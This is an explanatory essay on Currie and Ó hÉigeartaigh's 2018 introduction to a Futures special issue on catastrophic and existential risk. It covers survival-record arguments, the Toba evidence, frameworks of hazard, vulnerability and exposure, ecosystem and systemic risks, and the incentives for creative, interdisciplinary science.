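# Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 introduction to the Futures special issue on catastrophic and existential risk

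## What is this paper, and where did it come from?

*Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (2018), by Adrian Currie and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, introduces a special issue of *Futures*, an academic journal of futures studies. The issue contains fourteen papers on catastrophic and existential risk, meaning disasters that could harm all of humanity or wipe it out. The papers' subjects range from supervolcanoes and collapsing ecosystems to chemical weapons and criminal law. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh present the papers and use them to argue that researchers should change how they approach such disasters. The journal accepted the introduction on 5 July 2018, put it online on 11 July, and published it on pages 1 to 5 of volume 102, dated September 2018.

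Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh both worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies risks of human extinction or civilisational collapse and ways to reduce them. Currie, who edited the special issue, is a philosopher of science. At CSER he examined how the culture of science affects our ability to foresee and prevent rare, very damaging events, and after two years he took up a lectureship at Exeter, according to *Meet the researcher Adrian Currie*, an interview from CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's founding executive director, and the University of Cambridge now lists him as director of its AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme. Both men were part of the field they described. Each also has a paper in the issue, and their account of the field's growth includes CSER.

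That centre was very young. In CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that it had grown from one researcher to eight in a year, and that its early aim, beyond research, was to build a wider community of scholars, companies and policymakers working on these risks. The first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, held at Clare College from 12 to 14 December 2016, served that aim. CRASSH circulated the call for papers to graduate students and to early and mid-career researchers in the sciences, ethics and governance. One day dealt with machine intelligence, one with damage to the Earth's climate and ecosystems, and one with bioengineering. Many of the papers in the special issue began at the conference. Three of the keynote speakers listed in CSER's *CCCR 2016* later wrote for the issue: Claire Craig of the Royal Society, Jo Husbands of the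 US National Academies and the ecologist Peter Kareiva. No title in the special issue mentions AI, although machine intelligence had a full day of the conference.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation was the main funder. Its grant supported the conference and several of the publications, and the foundation also paid for Currie's research. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, gave a smaller grant for the conference, and CSER also thanks the Hauser-Raspe Foundation on its conference page.

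### Two kinds of catastrophe

The introduction's two central terms come from work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the first of them from a book he edited with Milan Ćirković. A global catastrophic risk is one that could do serious harm on a planetary scale. An existential risk is the most severe kind of global catastrophic risk, one that could end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or drastically and permanently destroy its potential to develop further. The difference is whether the world could recover. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's people, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), and the world recovered. It might not recover from an asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago, which was some ten kilometres across, though some scholars think that pockets of people would survive.

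An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the example of a nuclear war that people survive, but that damages the planet so badly that they struggle to rebuild civilisation. If they never rebuilt it, the catastrophe would be existential even if millions of people were still alive.

Neither definition is precise. The introduction sets no threshold for "serious harm". According to *No Place to Hide* (2026), an article on how different regions would withstand a global catastrophe, researchers now most often set the threshold at the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within months or years. The 1918 pandemic meets the introduction's definition but falls short of that threshold. The introduction's definition of existential risk also differs slightly from Bostrom's, which, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and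 Higgins restate it, concerns the potential for *desirable* development. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh omit "desirable", so their definition doesn't raise the question of who decides which futures are desirable. Critics have since faulted Bostrom over that question.

### The argument from past survival

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh open with an example of human resilience. Around 70,000 years ago, the human population may have shrunk to between three and ten thousand, possibly because of a supervolcanic eruption, yet the species survived this "bottleneck" and flourished. But today's societies are more interdependent than any before them, and their technology is unprecedented in power and scale. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore argue that past survival is no longer a reason to expect future survival, and that people urgently need a systematic understanding of what could cause a catastrophe.

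The inference relies on the unstated assumption that a track record is evidence about the future only so far as the conditions behind it still hold. An insurer, for example, would learn little about a driver's first week in a racing car from their thirty years without an accident on country roads. The conclusion removes a reason to expect survival, but it doesn't provide a reason to expect extinction. That would require examining particular threats, which is the research Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for.

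A year later, in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humans have survived to estimate limits on the risk of extinction from natural hazards. If the annual risk is a constant μ, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so a risk that high is all but ruled out. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so any higher risk is unlikely. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

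One objection is that only survivors can make this calculation, so the risk may always have been high and our ancestors lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that a lineage that survived high risk by luck would most likely have developed science early, before it could die out, and so would have a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of low risk. In their simplest model, correcting for survivorship changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The correction becomes severe only if developing science takes a long and almost fixed time. They find this implausible because some human groups showed modern behaviour more than 100,000 years before others did.

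For natural hazards, "no longer a reason" is too strong. Humanity's 200,000-year survival record is still a good reason to think that neither an asteroid nor a volcano will wipe us out in the next few centuries. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh are right about new technologies, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree with them, because we have no such record of living with nuclear weapons. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If we assume, purely for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than four times the most cautious upper bound on all natural risks together.

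Old hazards are harder to assess when they strike a new kind of society, and this is where the premise about interdependence matters. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report an objection from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the bound ignores how natural threats might interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow for this in part. They calculate that for a natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of extinction, modern conditions such as air travel would have to have multiplied the natural risk at least 14 times, or 870 times on their most optimistic bound. Increases that large seem unlikely, but the calculation covers only extinction. There was no global civilisation for nearly all of those 200,000 years, so the record provides almost no evidence about the other half of the definition, a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

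Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh concede in a footnote that the bottleneck's timing and extent, and the role of the Toba eruption in Sumatra, were in dispute. Most of the later evidence is against a near-extinction. In the University of Queensland's *Stone tools reveal humans survived volcanic super eruption* (2020), the archaeologist Chris Clarkson pointed to sites in southern Africa where people thrived after the eruption, and to genetic studies that find no clear bottleneck around 74,000 years ago. In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) studied yearly layers of mud in Lake Chala, in eastern Africa, and found modest cooling and a drought of less than two years. Geneticists do see a strong bottleneck about 62,000 years ago, for instance in *Resolving out of Africa event for Papua New Guinean population* (2025), but only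 in the populations that left Africa. Some researchers still see Toba as a regional disaster. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (2026), for example, names it as a possible cause of a gap in settlement there between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago. Ó hÉigeartaigh still spoke in the Templeton interview of an eruption that nearly wiped out humanity, but he now considers this unlikely.

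The argument depends little on whether humanity narrowly survived the Toba eruption. Humans have survived for 200,000 years either way, and a narrow escape would be odd proof of resilience, since it would equally suggest that one volcano had almost wiped them out. If Toba did little harm, the contrast between natural and man-made dangers is even greater.

### The field in 2018, and what was new

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe a field that was then about fifteen years old. They date its start to 2003, when the astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century?* and, by their dating, the Future of Humanity Institute was founded at Oxford. Most of the other institutions they list were founded after 2010: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2011), CSER and the Global Challenges Foundation (both 2012), an institute for "global survivability" at Kyoto University (2013), the Future of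 Life Institute (2014) and a group at Freiburg on law and governance (2016). Harvard and universities in Copenhagen, Gothenburg and Warwick had begun to offer courses or workshops. Governments had taken what Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh call early steps. The British government's chief scientific adviser gave existential risk a chapter in his 2014 annual report, and Finland sponsored a report on the subject in 2017. Older bodies with narrower interests, among them the Nuclear Threat Initiative, were widening their scope. The field was still some way from being an established discipline, as a 2019 *Guest editorial* in the journal *Foresight* acknowledged.

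Similar special issues had appeared before. *World Futures* devoted one to "survival research" in 2003, and *Futures* published one on human extinction in 2009 and another on confronting catastrophic threats in 2015. In their *Introduction* (2015) to the last of these, Baum and Tonn wrote that researchers were increasingly studying the various threats as "one integrated field", with contributions from economics, philosophy, astronomy and risk analysis. They complained that the literature had dwelt on the moral importance, probability and size of the threats and had neglected what to do about them. So two of the main themes of 2018, the involvement of many disciplines and a turn to practical action, had already appeared in *Futures* in 2015.

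Many of the practical proposals in the 2015 issue were for getting people through a disaster: refuges underground or in space, food from trees and natural gas if farming failed, and ways to survive a nuclear winter. Much of the 2018 issue concerns institutions that operate in ordinary times, such as parliaments, treaties, courts and the ethics of research. This focus had a precedent in one of Baum's own papers in the 2015 issue, which recommended building precautions into things people already care about. The 2018 issue's attention to slow and interacting causes of collapse is more clearly new.

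The table lists the papers in the order CSER announced them: three on global risks in general, five on specific risks and interventions, two on technology and ethics, and four on law and policy.

| Authors | Subject |
|---|---|
| Liu, Lauta and Maas | Slow collapse, and a typology of vulnerabilities and exposures |
| Avin and colleagues | Classifying global catastrophic risks |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | A colour-coded scale for explaining risks to policymakers |
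| Kareiva and Carranza | Ecosystem collapse |
| Denkenberger and Blair | Preventing or softening supervolcanic eruptions |
| Halstead | Research on cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere |
| Currie | The governance of geoengineering experiments |
| Kim and Song | Climate resilience in Korean cities |
| Husbands | Life-science research open to both good and harmful use |
| Aicardi and colleagues | Foresight and ethics in the Human Brain Project |
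| Crowley, Shang and Dando | The norm against chemical weapons |
| Binder | Criminal prosecution after disasters |
| Craig | Extreme risks in government policy |
| Jones, O'Brien and Ryan | Representing future generations in UK policymaking |

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh build a single argument from these. They say researchers have concentrated on knock-out events, which are single sudden disasters such as an asteroid impact, and on their direct consequences. Civilisation might also collapse from slower causes that reinforce one another, so researchers need to understand the systems a shock strikes as well as the shock. Data on such collapses are scarce and their indirect effects are hard to foresee, so the work requires many disciplines, methods from neighbouring fields and some systematic imagination. Scientists share responsibility for what others may do with their results, and those who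 study catastrophe must also work outside the university, with officials, technology companies and the public. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh do not want researchers to neglect sudden dangers in favour of slow ones, or more speculative technology in favour of present technology. Their largest claim is that concern for the long term and for the worst outcomes should become a standard part of how societies develop technology and design their institutions.

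## Should researchers look beyond sudden, single-cause catastrophes?

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh think researchers should look beyond sudden, single-cause catastrophes. In their view, research has focused mostly on knock-out events such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics, physics experiments that go disastrously wrong and the development of artificial superintelligence. Researchers who study only these may overlook the possibility that a civilisation declines over decades from several unspectacular causes at once.

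Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for researchers to study whole systems as well as shocks, because a shock that causes one society to collapse may barely affect another. They also want researchers to consider smaller hazards that wouldn't be considered existential on their own.

The claim that the field had neglected gradual or multi-cause catastrophes comes largely from within the special issue. Avin, Wintle and colleagues wrote in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* that research had mainly examined how one catastrophic event could lead to enormous loss of life. Liu, Lauta and Maas quoted them in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (reprinted in 2024), and Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of Avin's co-authors. Neither group counted publications to test the claim. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work on how catastrophes interact, so the field had not neglected the subject entirely.

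For evidence from outside the special issue, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a 2012 study by Mitchell, Roopnarine and Angielczyk of North American land ecosystems before the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. They take such research to suggest that an impact causes a mass extinction only if ecological communities have already lost resilience. The study's title makes the weaker claim that earlier changes "facilitated" the extinction.

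### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu and colleagues coined the phrase "boring apocalypse" for a collapse that needs no spectacular cause. They adapt a formula from the study of ordinary disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of harm. Vulnerability is a weakness in human society that lets the hazard do damage, and exposure is the contact between the hazard and that weakness. An earthquake, for example, endangers only buildings and institutions that are in an earthquake zone and cannot withstand it. Nobody can stop the earthquake, but people can strengthen the buildings or build them elsewhere.

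For a few hazards, a civilisation's vulnerability and exposure make no difference. If a physics experiment made this region of space uninhabitable, good government could not save anyone. But Liu and colleagues argue that an ordinary hazard could also cause an existential catastrophe if it struck a sufficiently vulnerable or exposed civilisation. The collapse would still need a trigger, but that could be a series of events too small for anyone to notice.

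They divide vulnerability into four kinds, three of which correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention.

| Kind | Source of the weakness | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Human existence itself | The need for a steady supply of food, water and air |
| Passive | Failure to act (omission) | No asteroid defence; no warning system for supervolcanoes |
| Active | Action without enough care (negligence) | Centralised power grids; worldwide reliance on a few staple crops |
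| Intentional | A deliberate choice (intention) | Nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning; software flaws that intelligence agencies keep secret |

Law and policy can do more about the kinds of vulnerability lower in the table. A government can change its nuclear doctrine, for example, but not people's need to breathe. The nuclear case also shows why someone might choose to be vulnerable. A state that is ready to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack risks responding to a false alarm, but it accepts that risk because readiness helps to deter its enemies.

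Exposure has four parallel kinds, and it too can be deliberate. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans, although the city remained unsafe even with better defences. Liu and colleagues argue that societies often make decisions for reasons other than survival. They don't condemn people who live in places like New Orleans, who may have good reasons to do with culture, history or livelihood.

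The categories overlap. Liu and colleagues admit that the line between passive and active vulnerability is thin for institutions, and they list national power grids under vulnerability but energy markets under exposure. The overlap does little harm when looking for weaknesses to repair, but anyone using the formula to calculate a risk might count the same weakness twice.

### How reducing a hazard can backfire

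Liu and colleagues' main practical warning is that easy fixes can delay harder reforms. A government that pays for faster vaccine production, for example, may treat the problem as solved. The resulting safety could be merely "symbolic", because the public would feel safer while society became more fragile. Even a world that had defeated pandemics and prevented nuclear war could fall apart decades later through social strife or ecosystem collapse.

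As an invented example, suppose a hazard has a 0.01 chance of occurring this century, vulnerability is 0.5 and exposure is 0.4. The risk is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002. A new technology that halves the hazard to 0.005 would also halve the risk to 0.001 if nothing else changed. But if complacency raises vulnerability to 0.9, the risk falls only to 0.005 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.0018, which is 10% below the original.

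In this example the fix still reduces the risk a little. It would increase the risk only if the product of vulnerability and exposure more than doubled. Vulnerability alone cannot more than double from 0.5, because its maximum is 1, but it has more room to rise in a society that starts out robust. If it rose from 0.2 to 0.9, the risk would more than double, from 0.0008 to 0.0018, despite the smaller hazard.

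Whether complacency has effects this large is an empirical question, and Liu and colleagues argue more from plausibility than from past cases. They only briefly mention a better example of the mechanism, the proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. This would reduce the hazard of warming, but it would create a vulnerability even if nobody became complacent, because the world would depend on the spraying and an interruption could do great damage. They concede that their own approach could go wrong in the same way, since attempts to remove vulnerabilities may create new risks.

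A formula that simply multiplies its factors doesn't show how changing one factor can alter another, as happens when a fix backfires. It also deals with one hazard at a time, so it misses two shocks that society could survive separately but not together. And it doesn't account for time. Soil erosion, for instance, is a process that gradually makes a society more vulnerable to other things, such as drought and war, rather than an event with a probability of occurring this century. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for danger than for calculating it.

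### Different disasters, the same failed harvest

Avin and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. They begin with what people need in order to survive and ask how it could fail everywhere. Their classification divides a global catastrophe into three parts:

- **A critical system** fails. This is any system whose disruption beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form, from the climate to the food supply.
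- **The failure or its cause spreads globally**, through air and water, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or by copying itself, as viruses do.
- **Prevention and mitigation fail**, because of individual misjudgement, badly designed institutions or a lack of international cooperation.

In their asteroid example, humanity lacks the technology to deflect the asteroid, so prevention fails. The impact throws up dust that spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin the global food system, and people starve far from the crater.

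A supervolcanic eruption could dim the sun and cause harvests to fail, and so could smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war. These disasters have quite different causes, and the experts who study them may rarely meet, but a way to produce food without sunlight would help with both. It would help even if nobody could say which disaster was more likely, which is why Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh think the method gets around some of our ignorance.

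Avin and colleagues caution that a measure that addresses several risks doesn't automatically deserve priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each disaster also matter. The effects of nuclear war are particularly uncertain. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, one team estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, while another predicts less soot and milder effects.

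The classification is also incomplete. Avin and colleagues place eight scenarios in a table of critical systems and means of spread, but they leave out the third part, failures of prevention, because including it would split every scenario into many. For example, a pandemic that begins with a laboratory accident calls for different precautions from one that begins with poor monitoring of animal disease. These human failures are what laws and institutions could most directly correct.

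Policymakers may need something simpler. For them, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) propose six colours, from white to purple, in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*. The colours are based mainly on the probability of human extinction in the next hundred years. Asteroids are green, supervolcanoes are yellow and full-scale nuclear war is orange.

### Ecosystems and combined stresses

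Kareiva and Carranza's *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse* makes the special issue's most detailed case for slow dangers, though it is sceptical about many of them. They examine the "planetary boundaries", proposed limits to environmental change beyond which the consequences for humanity could be disastrous. They judge that six of these are unlikely to involve existential risk: nitrogen, phosphorus, biodiversity, land use, airborne particles and chemical pollution. They think three do: climate change, disruption of the freshwater cycle and ocean acidification. They treat ozone depletion separately, as one that an international treaty is already reversing.

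Kareiva and Carranza's conclusion about biodiversity is their most surprising, since ecologists often present the loss of species as a threat to civilisation. They accept that the world might lose half its species, but they see no mechanism by which this would end civilisation. The number of species in any one place often stays about the same, because newcomers replace those that disappear. A loss of 90 per cent might end civilisation, but no one predicts that.

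The dangerous boundaries have two features that the others lack. The first is a delay between cause and harm. Britain passed pollution controls soon after a London smog killed 12,000 people in 1952, because the harm was immediate and obvious. Carbon dioxide does most of its damage long after its release, so there is less pressure to act. The second is positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. Unlike smog, warming does this, for instance by making soils release carbon, which causes further warming.

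Kareiva and Carranza worry most about what the ecologist Robert Paine called "double whammies", two stresses that do far more damage together than separately. In India in 2012, a heat wave raised demand for irrigation and air conditioning, the power grid failed, and more than 600 million people lost electricity. Air conditioning normally saves lives in hot weather, but here it helped cause the blackout that shut it off. In California in 2017, extreme rain damaged the spillways of the ageing Oroville Dam, and about 190,000 people had to leave their homes.

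These cases show that stresses can combine in ways planners fail to foresee, but not that such combinations threaten humanity, because each case was regional and people recovered. Kareiva and Carranza also use "existential" loosely, to mean the end of civilisation as we know it "either regionally or globally", whereas the introduction's definition excludes regional collapse. Crossing any of their three dangerous boundaries might cause a global catastrophe, but whether it would be permanent remains an open question.

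### Would slow stresses ever cause extinction?

Critics can go further and say that slow stresses hardly belong in the study of human extinction. The forum post *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* makes this case for damage to nature. If 99 per cent of species disappeared, people would probably be monitoring and managing the few that kept them alive, so the situation would resemble a farming disaster. It would also take something like a war or an extreme climate catastrophe to destroy so many species, so ecological collapse would be at most a final, additional cause of extinction.

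Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, which asks what could kill everyone and how likely it is, supports much of this. He finds it implausible that environmental degradation would directly cause full extinction. But nuclear war also seems unlikely to him to cause extinction directly, and he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic would do it. If researchers ignored everything that couldn't wipe out humanity on its own, they would have to drop several sudden disasters as well.

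Disasters could also combine. A world recovering from nuclear war, for example, might be unable to mount a mission to deflect an asteroid. In the worst mass extinctions, several stresses probably reinforced one another, and the asteroid of 66 million years ago struck an environment that volcanic eruptions had already damaged. Still, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls total extinction a very high bar, even for several threats together. Humans can store food, move and plan, so the extinctions of other species are only a loose comparison.

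The objection therefore largely succeeds as an argument about extinction. It is much weaker against the other half of the definition, a collapse from which the survivors never recover, which the review mostly sets aside. Its strength there depends on how often a collapse would be permanent. Turchin and Denkenberger put the chance that a collapse of civilisation would become an existential catastrophe at one in ten. If they are right, a slow process with a 1 per cent chance of bringing down civilisation would matter as much as a sudden event with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction. But their figure is a guess, and past collapses can't confirm it, because other societies always survived elsewhere.

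### Where would the field stop?

If the field includes small hazards and slow stresses, it is hard to say what it should exclude. Poor harvests, distrust of government and ageing dams could all contribute to some imaginable collapse. A field that covered them all would have no distinct subject and would duplicate the work of people who know far more about farming, politics and dams.

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that strict bounds may be difficult to set, so they distinguish two meanings of "existential risk". As a *field*, it covers both sudden events and slower or cascading ones that could threaten humanity, along with methods for predicting and reducing these risks. As a *framework*, it is a way to judge other things by their effect on global risk. Someone might use it to assess a new technology, or to ask whether scientific and political institutions are ready for dangers on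 this scale.

The distinction solves part of the problem. An engineer who asks whether a power grid could fail across a continent is using the framework without having to become an existential risk researcher, and the field doesn't have to absorb electrical engineering. But the distinction doesn't settle which slow processes belong in the field, because with enough imagination one can describe a way for almost any stress to end civilisation.

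Avin and colleagues' classification could supply a stricter test, although they didn't design it for that purpose. To include a stress in the field, a researcher would have to name the critical system it threatens, explain how the damage would become global and say why people would fail to stop it. Fertiliser pollution in one river basin would fail because the damage wouldn't become global, while a disease that could destroy a staple crop on every continent might pass. The test would exclude some dangers that nobody yet understands, but researchers would at least have to describe a mechanism.

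Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that attention to one kind of risk need not detract from attention to another. This is true of ideas, since a better understanding of food supplies helps with both asteroids and droughts. But salaries and grants are harder to share, so a small field that broadens its scope without growing will have fewer people working on each danger.

### Systemic risk and worst cases

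Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject with eleven co-authors in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard et al., 2025). They start from the fact that trade, travel, communication and politics now form one global system. They argue that nearly every global catastrophe would depend on how this system responded, and that the system produces many of the worst hazards, including climate change and nuclear weapons.

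They keep hazard and vulnerability from the older formula and add two elements. *Amplification* occurs when a hazard leads to much more harm than its direct impact. In March 2021, for example, a ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. *Latent risk* lies dormant until conditions change. The proposal to cool the planet with particles is also an example of this, because sudden warming would become a danger only if the spraying stopped. These additions address two of the gaps in the simple product by accounting for chains of events and the passage of time.

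Arnscheidt and colleagues also explain that vulnerability may be growing because the world has become more interconnected, less diverse and more reliant on complex technology. They compare interconnection to tying together a hundred ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder is less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Similarly, trade can make up for a bad harvest in one country but also spread the effects of a larger failure. Overcoming many small crises is therefore poor evidence that the system could survive a big one.

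Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has limits. It isn't a complete causal model, and talking about a "global system" can obscure the responsibility of particular companies and governments. It also doesn't estimate how likely any catastrophe is, so it can't show how much effort slow stresses deserve compared with sudden ones.

A literature survey by Arnscheidt and colleagues suggests that the change Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted had only partly happened. Research on systemic risk (risk that arises from the connections within a system) usually covers disasters well short of a global catastrophe and covers few hazards other than climate change. Research on the worst cases has often equated risk with hazard. Arnscheidt and colleagues conclude that connections between the two bodies of research "remain limited", even though they complement each other.

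## Why does the study of these risks need many disciplines, and does it have them?

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh want research on catastrophic risk to become more multidisciplinary, more creative and more applied. They don't set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it rests on four premises:

1. Global catastrophes are rare or have never happened, so researchers have few data and few past events to learn from.
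2. Nobody understands the indirect effects of many risks well.
3. The paths from a first shock to a global catastrophe cross subjects that no single discipline covers.
4. Findings reduce risk only if somebody uses them.

The most direct reason to involve many disciplines is that understanding how a catastrophe could unfold takes knowledge from many subjects. An extreme solar flare, for example, could knock out satellites and temporarily strip away the ozone layer. A physicist can estimate how often the sun produces such flares, and an engineer can work out which equipment would fail, but neither can say how trade, hospitals and governments would cope with all the failures at once.

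The shortage of data is a weaker reason to involve many disciplines, because it might equally be a reason for better statistics. But researchers without direct evidence have to piece together indirect evidence, which is spread across disciplines. Much of the expertise already exists. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh point to established communities that study single threats, disaster response or the communication of risk, and they want stronger connections between them. They also want to borrow methods. Kim and Song's paper on Korean cities, for instance, uses the Delphi technique, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds.

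### Research that might raise or lower the risk

John Halstead's paper in the special issue illustrates how hard indirect effects are to judge. He asks whether research into cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles would increase or reduce existential risk overall. Warming of more than 6°C would push temperatures far outside anything *Homo sapiens* has experienced, so a way to cool the planet quickly might prevent a catastrophe. But governments might cut emissions more slowly if they expected a technical remedy, and the world might come to depend on the spraying.

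Halstead calls this predicament "complex cluelessness", a term from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. There are plausible reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them against each other. This is more troubling than choosing between two identical roads, where someone can't know which one leads to an accident, but has no reason to prefer either and may as well toss a coin.

The reasons in Halstead's case come from different fields. Climate scientists can estimate the effects of the particles, but it takes political scientists to assess whether politicians would relax their efforts to cut emissions. A team that includes both is less likely to overlook something important. It may still be unable to decide, since each new discipline can add considerations to both sides without establishing how much any of them should count.

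### Preventing an eruption

Denkenberger and Blair's survey of ways to prevent or soften supervolcanic eruptions is the introduction's example of creativity. They ask whether anyone could interfere with the eruption itself, although people usually treat a volcano as a hazard they can only prepare for. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe many of the proposals as ambitious and untested, but think it essential to assess the whole range of options systematically because such disasters are so rare.

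Assessing an intervention matters as much as imagining it. An attempt to calm a volcano could presumably go wrong, so someone has to compare the danger of trying with the danger of doing nothing. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh ask which risks and sacrifices people would be willing to accept. Volcanologists can't answer that alone, especially if people living nearby would bear most of the risk while the rest of the world got most of the benefit.

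### What politicians and scientists fear

Claire Craig's paper is about using research in government. Craig, a co-author of the chief scientific adviser's 2014 report, draws on the British government's response to the Fukushima nuclear disaster. She observes that politicians worry about failing to act when they should, while scientists may worry more about reporting a finding that turns out to be weak.

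Both fears can be reasonable, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a danger is real, in which case it will cost £100 million, and a £1 million precaution would prevent the whole loss. The expected loss is £2 million, so a minister would be right to pay for the precaution, even though a scientist would be wrong to announce that the danger exists. If the scientist stays silent until the evidence is strong, the minister may never hear about a danger worth guarding against.

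Kareiva and Carranza fear that films about environmental disasters lead the public to look for existential risks in the wrong places. They complain that the cause in these films is greedy companies or a flawed society, and never ignorance of how ecosystems work.

### Cold and hot searches

Even if the field needs bold work across disciplines, individual scientists may have good reasons to avoid it. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, a companion paper published in 2019, Currie argues that modern science rewards caution. He describes research as a search through a space of possible answers. In a "cold" search, researchers methodically examine the area around the answers they already expect. In a "hot" search, they jump to distant answers, much as molecules move more erratically when they have more energy.

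Most people asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 say 9. But the sequence could also be 1 followed by the odd prime numbers, which would make the next number 11. A cold searcher tries 9 and similar answers, while a hot searcher is more willing to try answers that seem unlikely. Currie defines a person's creativity as proportional to how likely they are to try a distant solution, where distance depends on their prior expectations.

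On his account, a community is creative if its members are likely to explore a wide range of ideas between them. Even cautious members can do this if they start far apart, as a volcanologist, a lawyer and a nutritionist would if each stayed close to their own field. This is another reason to involve many disciplines.

Currie builds on the philosopher Kyle Stanford's account of why science has become more conservative. Scientists depend on their peers' approval for jobs, publications and grants. Funders want to know in advance what a project will achieve, which is hard to predict for exploratory work. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea also risks the careers of junior staff. Work that crosses disciplines often ends up in less prestigious journals, and even open-minded interest in a radical idea can damage a scientist's reputation. Competition for jobs is severe. *Nature*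 reported in 2017 that only three or four in every hundred British PhD students would get a permanent university post.

Currie accepts that cold searches may be the best strategy for most of science. He thinks existential risk is different because the events are unprecedented, the systems involved are hard to isolate and study, and researchers don't know which dangers they should be studying. If they have little idea where the answers are, they have less reason to keep their search close to where they started.

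Currie calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives encourage the results people want, given the particular difficulties of the subject. Scientists will adapt to whatever incentives they face, so for existential risk those incentives would have to reward exploration. His examples of early experiments of this kind are US National Science Foundation grants for exploratory research and the journal *PLOS ONE*, which publishes any result judged methodologically sound. He doesn't propose a programme of reform, and he warns that such experiments put scientists' livelihoods at risk, so they should come with safety nets.

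Currie concedes that his definition doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. The philosopher Mike Schneider raises a related objection, drawing on remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who thinks fundamental physics has suffered because theorists leap too readily to speculative ideas instead of building on what they've learned from successful theories. Such a community would seem creative by Currie's measure, but its research might be unhealthy. Schneider concludes that philosophers don't yet understand how creativity, conservatism and healthy inquiry are related. For existential risk, the objection suggests that hot searches are useful only if someone also checks the ideas they produce, as Denkenberger and Blair try to do.

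### Can bold research reproduce itself?

O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, uses a computer model to explore another possible cause of caution. In the model, successful research groups produce students who found their own groups and keep their teacher's style. A safe or risky style can therefore spread through the community without anyone choosing it, much as a trait spreads through a population. The paper grew out of a workshop that CSER funded and Currie helped to organise.

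The model starts with 100 groups, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking. A conservative project succeeds 80 per cent of the time and earns one unit of credit, meaning recognition and the professional rewards that come with it. A risky project succeeds less often but earns more credit when it does, and some risk-taking groups are much better at such projects than others. In each round, the oldest group in a random sample closes, and then the group with the most credit in another random sample founds a new group. O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each combination of settings.

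Selection often favoured risk-taking groups. In one set of simulations, where a risky success earned ten units, the average risk-taking group could expect about 0.5 units a round at the start and a conservative group 0.8, yet the two styles won equally often. This was because risk-taking groups vary widely. With those settings, almost a third of them can never succeed, but the best succeed up to 18 per cent of the time and earn about 1.8 units a round. Only groups near the top reproduce, so the best risk-takers affect the outcome far more than the failures do. Fiercer competition strengthened the effect, although Stanford had suggested that competition makes science more conservative.

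In O'Connor's model, conservative science tended to take over when success at risky science was hard to pass on. A student can learn to document salamanders as well as the teacher did, but Einstein's student can't simply produce another theory of relativity. O'Connor represented this by giving the students of risk-takers a new success rate at random, so the most successful groups no longer produced equally successful students. Larger rewards for breakthroughs may therefore do little in the long run if the next generation can't repeat that success.

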